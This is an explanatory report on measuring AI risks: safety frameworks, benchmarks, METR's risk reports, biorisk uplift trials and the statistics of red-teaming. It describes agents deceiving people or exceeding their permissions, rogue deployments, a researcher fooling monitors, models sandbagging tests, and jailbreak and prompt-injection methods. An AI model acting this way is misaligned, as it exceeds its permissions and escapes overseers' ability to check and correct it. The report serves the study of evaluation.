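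Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, led that work. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* dates her group's founding to 2022. The group announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it became METR, a non-profit third-party evaluator. So specialists had started building tools for the most speculative of the six harms before the release of the chatbot that made that harm a popular subject.

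METR started evaluating models early but published evaluations irregularly. The list of model evaluations in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* begins with GPT-4 and Claude on 17 March 2023. The next entry is GPT-4o, on 7 August 2024, nearly 17 months later. During those months METR's staff worked on methods and advised companies, but the list shows no new evaluations of particular models. In the same period, public concern jumped and governments held their first summit on AI safety. METR published three evaluations in 2024, including GPT-4o, then nine in 2025 and two in 2026, when it was putting more effort into assessing whole companies.

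The early work also had gaps. OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding experts probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind, and that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries. Its list of the experts' fields does not mention psychology. In April 2025, more than two years after GPT-4's release, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It then explained that its pre-release tests did not include one for flattery. In October 2025, the company announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests, and it reported results for GPT-5.1 the next month.

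### From a general guide to safety frameworks

The first major tool to appear after ChatGPT was the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It was not a response to ChatGPT, because Congress had requested it two years before. The framework is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. Organisations choose their own tests and decide what results are acceptable. A bank and a hospital can therefore both use the guide, but neither can learn from it whether a particular system is safe enough.

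In the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey of organisations, 33% named the NIST guide as an influence on their responsible AI practices in 2025, and 36% named ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI from December 2023. Both were new entries that year. The European Union's general data protection law, which predates the chatbots by several years, was still the most common influence, at 60%.

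Barnes worked with Anthropic on the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. TIME describes it as a pledge to pause development beyond certain thresholds until the matching tests and safeguards were ready. Anthropic has since weakened the pledge. OpenAI followed with a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 developers promised to publish their own frameworks. By the end of 2025, enough frameworks existed for Bengio and colleagues to compare those of twelve companies.

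These frameworks rely mainly on if-then commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must tighten security and restrict and monitor the model's use. OpenAI's framework has two levels. At "High", a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must add safeguards. At "Critical", it could create new routes, and OpenAI must stop development until the safeguards meet a stricter standard. Meta's framework rules out releasing a model at its own "High" level.

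The frameworks cover the six harms unevenly. Of the twelve that Bengio and colleagues summarise, 11 list biological or chemical weapons and 11 list cyberattacks or malicious software. Nine list some form of loss of control, if that includes AI that automates AI research. Only Nvidia's and Cohere's mention discrimination. None has a category for false statements or emotional dependence, although three cover manipulation. Companies have therefore set thresholds mostly for harms that are rare or have not happened yet, and hardly any for those that users encounter every day. One argument for this is that ordinary product testing and consumer law can deal with a wrong answer but can do little after an epidemic. That argument is weaker for emotional dependence, which can also be severe.

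Bengio and colleagues consider the effect of the frameworks uncertain. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on risk, unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power, which state a maximum probability of disaster that engineers can compare with their estimates. A few companies, including xAI and the coding start-up Magic, tie their thresholds to benchmark scores. These thresholds are clear, but benchmark scores don't estimate risk. Outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks are rare, and no standard audit exists.

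### Shared benchmarks

Tests that anyone could run on many models appeared in large numbers in 2024. At least six of the responsible-AI benchmarks that Stanford HAI tracks date from that year, including Cybench for hacking and SimpleQA for factual accuracy. Two broader efforts followed late that year.

Stanford researchers released HELM Safety in November 2024. It combines five existing benchmarks, which cover social bias, self-harm and abuse, harassment and misinformation, hostile conversations, and refusals of harmless requests. Each model's overall score is its mean across the five, on a scale from 0 to 1. Stanford HAI reports that most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, so the suite no longer separates them well. The mean can also hide a serious weakness. A model that scores 0.99 on four of the benchmarks and 0.79 on the fifth still averages 0.95.

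MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, released AILuminate the next month. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and child exploitation, and grades systems on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". A separate version, still in beta, repeats the tests while testers try to get round the model's defences. Nearly every system did worse under attack, and some fell by a full grade or more. MLCommons identified the models in that version only by number, so customers could not use the results to choose between them.

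Testing for false statements has matured furthest, according to Stanford HAI, but the results still depend on the test. On a benchmark from the company Vectara, the 15 leading models added false information to between 1.8% and 5.4% of their summaries of news articles. On AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 difficult questions that rewards a model for admitting ignorance, the hallucination rates of 26 models ranged from 22% to 94%. The two scales are not comparable, and the first would be more useful to a newsroom that wants summaries, while the second would be more useful to a lawyer who wants a model to answer questions from memory.

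Tests for emotional dependence are much newer. INTIMA, from August 2025, tested four models with 368 prompts based on psychological research into how people bond with machines. It sorted each reply by whether it encouraged companionship, kept a boundary or did neither. All four models encouraged companionship more often than they kept boundaries. The test measures how models tend to reply in short exchanges. Nobody has yet shown that a model with a better score leaves its users less dependent or less lonely after a year.

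### METR's Frontier Risk Report

On 19 May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, a different kind of tool that aimed to judge a company's whole situation rather than score one model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR combined these with six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own systems) and a collection of incidents in which agents had overstepped their bounds or been deceptive.

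METR examined whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that in early 2026 the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

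This is closer to a risk estimate than any benchmark result, because it covers an agent's abilities, its tendencies and the defences it would face. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of tendency or to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour, and relied more on what agents had actually done. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain lasting power.

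The conclusion is still a qualitative judgement, and another team with the same evidence might draw the line elsewhere. It also applies to February and March 2026, so it was about two months old when it was published. Earlier tests of loss of control were narrower. According to the survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), METR has argued that autonomy does not directly enable a catastrophe in the way that skill with weapons does. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, charts results on simplified versions of self-replication and AI research.

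In November 2026 METR followed up with a study of a single company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's 11-week investigation found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of help from AI. This rate is a measure of how quickly the risk may change, which affects how long any test result stays valid.

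### What developers report

Leading developers rarely publish results on shared responsible-AI benchmarks. Stanford HAI looked for published results for seven prominent models from late 2025 or earlier on nine ability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks. Developers had reported 36 of 63 possible results for ability and five of 63 for responsible AI.

Almost all the developers reported results for their models' abilities. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to attempts to get round a model's refusals. Stanford HAI had noted the same imbalance in its two previous annual reports, so the shortage of benchmarks in 2023 cannot fully explain it.

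Developers run their own safety tests, as their system cards show. In 100 trials, GPT-4o completed none of OpenAI's tasks, one of which was to build part of a system for fraud. OpenAI also disclosed that the model had completed some of the steps and wasted much of its time on simple programming mistakes. These details are more informative than the score alone, since such mistakes tend to disappear in later models. But readers cannot compare the result with those for Claude or Gemini, whose developers used different tasks.

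The reply convincingly answers the charge that companies do no testing. It also weakens the comparison in another way, because some of the nine benchmarks were already poor tests by 2025. A developer that replaces an easy public test of hacking with a harder private one has improved its measurement, but still has a blank in the table. Keeping a test of biological knowledge private also avoids spreading hazardous information and helps keep the answers out of training data.

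These reasons do not explain every missing score. BBQ contains nothing dangerous, costs little to run and is already part of HELM Safety, yet most of the seven developers gave no score for it. The companies do report the same ability benchmarks as their rivals, including ones with well-known flaws. Stanford HAI points out that public comparison sites also mostly rank models on reasoning, coding and mathematics. There are therefore more safety tests than the table suggests, but they do little to help a customer or regulator tell which of two models is safer.

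### How well do the safeguards work?

Safeguards work well against ordinary users but much less well against skilled attackers. Bengio and colleagues rate filters on a model's inputs and outputs as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks still get past them. They also find that removing harmful material from the training data works for some broad subjects, such as hazardous biology, but less well for narrow behaviours. Methods for making a trained model "unlearn" a subject are less reliable, because a determined user can often restore the knowledge.

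Developers also use examples of known attacks to train models to refuse, but they need the examples first. An attacker can write a request in Morse code or a little-used language, or split it into questions that each look innocent. Someone who wants to steal a car might ask in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another which wires connect to it. A filter that checks one conversation at a time will miss the attack. A public contest collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

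Government testers have had similar success. Pillay (2024), in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*, reports that the US AI Safety Institute got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of its attempts. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, after six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) adds that OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said its own testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. OpenAI may well be right, but the institute could not properly test that version, so the only evidence for the released safeguards came from OpenAI.

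Developers' own figures, charted by Bengio and colleagues, show some progress against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. The share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell between May 2024 and August 2025, but was still fairly high. The need for hours of expert effort is a real obstacle for a casual criminal but a minor one for a government or a well-funded gang, particularly if the method then spreads online.

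Developers try to make up for weak safeguards by combining several. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, all three together miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one attack in a thousand. If the same trick defeats all three, they miss one in ten, no better than a single filter. The true figure lies somewhere between, and it depends on how often the filters fail together. An attacker who looks for a method that works on every layer will push it towards the worse end. So the strength of each safeguard, measured separately, does not give the strength of the whole.

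Agent monitoring has had at least one demanding test, in which a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most capable models still did their hard thinking in readable text, so evading the monitors as the researcher did would have been very hard for them. That protection depends on how companies train their models. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model that learns to produce harmless-looking reasoning may also learn to mislead whoever reads it.

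Reducing one harm can also increase another. The standard way to train a chatbot to be helpful is to reward answers that people rate highly. This can encourage flattery, which people often like but which is a poor trait in a companion for someone lonely or unwell. Stanford HAI describes experiments on face-analysis systems in which a technique for protecting privacy reduced fairness and cut accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. Those were small, specialised models, and there is no common method for measuring such trade-offs in large ones.

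Almost all of this evidence comes from tests and contests. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how safeguards perform across the many ways people use AI in practice, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose. A company can count the requests that its filters block, but it can't count the harmful ones that get through because it doesn't notice them.

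## Why is a risk harder to measure than an ability?

To measure an ability, testers need a model and some tasks to give it. To measure a risk, they also need to know who will use the model, what those users lack, what other obstacles they face and how much damage would follow. For biological weapons, there is less evidence on each successive question, and some of it would be unethical to collect.

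### From the quiz to the laboratory

Quiz results are the easiest evidence to collect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology. The score shows that the model has knowledge a weapon-maker might need, but not whether a beginner would ask the right questions, spot a wrong answer or manage to follow the instructions.

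An uplift study gets closer to measuring risk by testing how much a model helps people. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology and gave them eight groups of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). With AI they also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results, although the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

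Making a weapon also takes manual work, and the evidence that AI helps with that is much weaker. The largest laboratory trial so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models with the misuse filters turned off. The others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

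The trial was too small to show that AI gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, they would have needed more than 400 people in each group for a 90% chance. The confidence interval for the main result runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the AI group had a higher completion rate. A later analysis that pooled the tasks put the typical benefit at about 1.4 times, again with a range that includes no benefit.

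It is also unclear whether lack of manual skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. In one task, participants had to pick the right DNA fragments from a set of 17 before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a workable plan for their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded, so the success rate for the manual work was 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. The models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the trial probably understates what a beginner could do with a current model. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*,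 add that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

Researchers may not ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they test substitute tasks, and every substitute leaves something out. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) describes an Anthropic trial in which participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer important errors than those with only the internet. Anthropic then added its May 2025 safeguards. An earlier Anthropic trial of basic laboratory procedures, in 2024, had found no benefit.

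A planning trial can cover the whole route to a weapon but leaves out the manual work, which laboratory trials test for only part of the route. Making either kind of trial more realistic is itself risky. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warns that building a test may involve carrying out a step in developing a weapon.

### From the laboratory to an attack

Even if a perfect trial showed that AI doubles a beginner's chance of making a virus, the risk would depend on how many people want to make one. There is no good way to count them, because few would admit it in a survey and attacks have been too rare to give a reliable rate.

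Developers can at least look for suspicious users. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases, which Anthropic published that September, of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. This does not prove that any of them wanted a weapon. Because they were scientists, trials with beginners reveal little about how much the model would have helped them. Anthropic also sees only its own users, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no record with any developer. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a weapons project without instructions, but capable agents have not existed for long.

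An attacker would also need materials and enough time to work without getting caught. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the research institute RAND recommends several layers of defence, including limits on access, screening of materials and detection of misuse, because it thinks no single safeguard can be enough. Changes in these defences can change the risk from a model without changing the model or its test scores. In the autumn of 2026 Homeland Security Newswire listed a story from *Science* about new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA. If the rules work, they have reduced the risk from every existing model. It is difficult to find out how well they work, because a full test would mean trying to buy dangerous DNA.

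Severity is the hardest part to measure. A biological attack might fail and harm nobody, or it might release a contagious virus that kills millions. The harm depends on the pathogen, how it spreads and how quickly health authorities respond. Researchers can't test this by experiment, so they have to rely on past epidemics and expert judgement.

### Estimates of the whole risk

A few researchers have tried to put numbers on the whole chain. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a simple model from historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. Suppose that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. In Righetti's model the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by bioterrorism then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected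 deaths a year. These figures imply a very deadly epidemic:

12,000 ÷ (1.0% − 0.15%) ≈ 1.4 million deaths

GovAI's web page for the same study gives somewhat lower figures, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. If every such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the increase would add 1,200 expected deaths a year. That is a tenth of Righetti's figure, although 100,000 is presumably a minimum. The two studies give similar probabilities. The expected deaths depend mostly on how many people a typical epidemic would kill, which neither a quiz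 nor a laboratory trial measures.

These estimates are systematically collected opinions, and the laboratory trial provides some evidence of how accurate such opinions are. Before seeing the results, experts and forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would complete the core tasks. The true figures were about 5% and 7%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that "superforecasters", people with strong prediction records, did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. That seems reasonable, since beginners' lack of laboratory skill is only one obstacle.

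In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts predicted that two measures together would bring the risk back close to its original level. One was to keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaks. The other was to screen DNA orders and the customers who place them. If they are right, a large part of the risk depends on policy and would not show up in any test of the model.

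### Why a test can find an ability but not rule it out

A single success proves that a model can do something, but a failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability. The testers may have written a poor prompt, left out a tool the model needed or stopped too early. The model may have refused, or recognised the test and done badly on purpose.

*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's full ability. Testers try better prompts, add tools, allow more time and attempts, remove the training that makes the model refuse, or train it further on the task. These steps can change the result a lot. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than the beginners who were using them, so the beginners left much of the models' ability unused. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

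Testers have to decide what kind of user to imitate. A beginner with four hours of training in how to use AI will get less out of a model than a team of specialists with months to work on it, and a determined attacker may fall anywhere between the two. However much effort testers put in, their result is a lower bound on the model's ability. More work might raise the score, but they can't tell by how much from the score alone.

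One remedy is a positive control, a model known to have the ability. If testers can draw the ability out of the control nine times in ten, their failure to find it in a new model is evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that AI companies routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. A control helps less if the new model detects the test and behaves differently as a result.

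### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers send a model *n* harmful requests and it refuses every one. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or one harmful answer in 1,000. If the released model receives a million relevant requests a day, as many as 1,000 harmful answers a day would be consistent with the perfect test result. The true number may be zero, but the testers would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one a day.

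Kaur also calculated how often a model with a given rate of harmful answers would get a perfect score by luck:

| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

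AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100. Sets of this size are adequate for common harms. If a model causes a harm once in 100 requests, 299 prompts are enough to cut its chance of passing by luck to 5%, a result Kaur uses against critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless. But a model that causes a harm once in 100,000 requests will almost always get the same perfect score on these tests as a model that never causes it.

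### Why trials are not samples of use

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent and drawn from the requests the model will receive in use. Test prompts are usually neither independent nor drawn from those requests.

Test prompts are not independent because designers tend to write many variants of a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of trials, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family of variants and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 trials without a harmful answer then count as about 880 independent trials, and the upper bound on harmful answers rises from 1,000 a day to roughly 3,400.

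The way developers count can hide this problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on an older model, Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one harmful answer. For one of those four, about half of the sampled answers were harmful. The report doesn't give the number of harmful answers out of all 1,640, even though users see individual answers. An attacker can also repeat a prompt. If half the answers to it are harmful, someone who tries it five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one.

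Benchmark prompts also don't represent real use. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real questions to chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This is partly intentional, since most users are not attackers. The prompts should be compared with real attacks instead, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. Attackers also drop requests that fail, repeat those that work and tell others about them, so the rate of harmful answers can rise after release even if the model stays the same.

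### What red-teaming can establish

Red teams avoid some of these problems because they hunt for weaknesses instead of sampling requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes red-teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities, but cautions that systems that behave safely in simple, controlled settings often fail in more complex ones. It is harder to know what to conclude when a good red team finds nothing.

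Kaur's answer is that it depends on how often the same team would succeed against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. Suppose it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The weight of one failed campaign is the ratio of the two chances of failure:

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

The failed campaign therefore cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. In Kaur's example, a fixed benchmark for a harm with a rate of one in 1,000 would need about 4,400 prompts to reduce them as much. But a red team that can break almost any model is poor at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones. If the team also breaks 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, and the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5.

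These percentages are illustrations, and testers rarely know the real ones. Testers can also easily overstate the number of trials. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial rather than 100. In nine public documents from developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful answers and attempts. Without those numbers and a description of the attack, readers can't sensibly compare one company's success rate with another's. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates count as measurements, and cites Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a qualitative approach that can precede quantitative tests.

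Successful attacks are also limited evidence of risk. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful text appears, so they don't show whether anyone could use it. A red team's success is therefore closer to a quiz result than to an uplift study.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) object more broadly. They argue that many of the 21 laws, policies and other governance documents they reviewed call for evidence that tests of behaviour cannot supply, such as proof that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective throughout testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one, so more tests of the same kind would not help. They accept that such tests are enough to show that an ability exists or to put limits on bias.

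The argument is strongest for deliberate concealment. For an ordinary lack of ability, a test with a good positive control still provides evidence, though never proof.

Seth and Sankarapu also want evidence from inside the model, such as results from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Those results are impressive, but rarity is a problem here too. If 100 answers in a million are deceptive, the probes will catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers. Seth and Sankarapu say that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap, and outside testers seldom have the access to use them.

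### Does a test measure what it names?

Even a large test with independent trials may have low *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. For instance, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model that scores well on it may still do poorly at arithmetic with large numbers.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Of these, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 27% relied at least partly on readily available data. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half came with any evidence of construct validity.

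The percentages are uncertain because reviewers of the same papers agreed only moderately. Most of the benchmarks tested abilities, and about 8% concerned alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. Validity is probably harder to achieve for alignment benchmarks, since people can agree much more easily on whether a sum is correct than on what counts as harm.

Fairness tests for hiring software show how a measure can describe harm but miss risk. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 21 common measures could express a probability, and that researchers reported results without any measure of variation 75% of the time. Under a common legal rule of thumb, a tool is unfair if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. A tool that averages 85% looks acceptable, but if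 its results vary widely, it will often fall below 80%, and the average doesn't show this.

An experiment with warm-sounding models shows how a change in behaviour can escape the usual tests. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the chatbot's side of real conversations in a friendlier style and trained five models on the result. Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points on plain questions and 11.9 points when users said they were sad, so the headline increase of 10 to 30 points evidently describes the worse cases.

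The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models in a cold style, and these made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. This suggests that the warmth caused the extra errors, rather than the retraining itself.

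Some standard benchmarks would have revealed the problem. Errors rose by 8.4 points on TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of common misconceptions. A developer who tested only knowledge, mathematics and refusals would have missed the problem, and even TruthfulQA does not include questions from unhappy users.

### When a rough measure is enough

Decisions need not wait for a precise estimate of risk. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) propose matching the effort of testing to the decision at hand. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate serious risks, but EU law also forbids regulators from imposing burdens out of proportion to their purpose.

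One proposal is to start with cheap tests. A model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to manage the real one, so the testers can stop. If it passes or the result is unclear, they move on to more realistic and expensive tests. For hacking, the first test might be HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that still can't exploit the flaw is probably not much of a threat, but success is only a weak sign of danger. CyberGym, at the other end of the range, has the model find and exploit many different flaws under realistic conditions, at a much higher cost.

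This is a sensible way to save effort, but it relies on good elicitation, because a model that fails an easy test only because it was poorly prompted would not be given the harder ones. Mougan and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no settled method yet for weighing the information from a test against its burden.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts out undecided and regards an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To accept that a harm occurs at half of some feared rate, this regulator should require 915 clean prompts if the feared rate is one in 100, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. A test with 915 prompts is easy to arrange, but one with 92,097 is far beyond current benchmarks, so the regulator would need other evidence, such as an uplift study or a red team with a known success rate.

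A rough estimate is good enough when every plausible value leads to the same decision. The two studies of biological risk imply from 1,200 to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. A misuse filter that prevented just 5% of the lower figure would save an expected 60 lives a year, which would justify considerable expense and some inconvenience to biologists. Whether to withhold a model that also helps researchers develop vaccines is a much closer decision, and a tenfold uncertainty could change it.

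## Why do tests go out of date so quickly?

A test that is good enough for a decision this year may be useless for the same decision next year because the models have improved. Most benchmarks can't measure abilities beyond their hardest tasks, and the abilities of leading models have been growing exponentially towards that limit. Adding harder tasks takes months of skilled work and keeps a benchmark useful for surprisingly little extra time. Tests of behaviour also go out of date because models get better at recognising them.

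METR's suite of software tasks is the best-documented example. METR released an enlarged version on 29 January 2026. On 8 May, 99 days later, it warned that the suite could no longer reliably measure the strongest models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as fast as they can with roughly the same instructions and tools as the model. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* lists reference points that include training a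 classifier, at about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists attempts to fool it, at about four hours.

The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. With *h* = 16 hours and *b* = 1, the model would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

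A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

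### Running out of hard tasks

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. If the model completes nearly everything, the data contain no clear drop in success, and the fitted curve gives only a guess at where the drop would come.

In the January version, METR raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But The Decoder notes that only five take people 16 hours or more, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that none takes longer than 30 hours.

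Long tasks are scarce mainly because one person has to design each task and another has to complete it. METR measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that only very good programmers can finish a task of more than eight hours, so fewer people can provide human times as tasks get longer.

The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models as they approached the ceiling.

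| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

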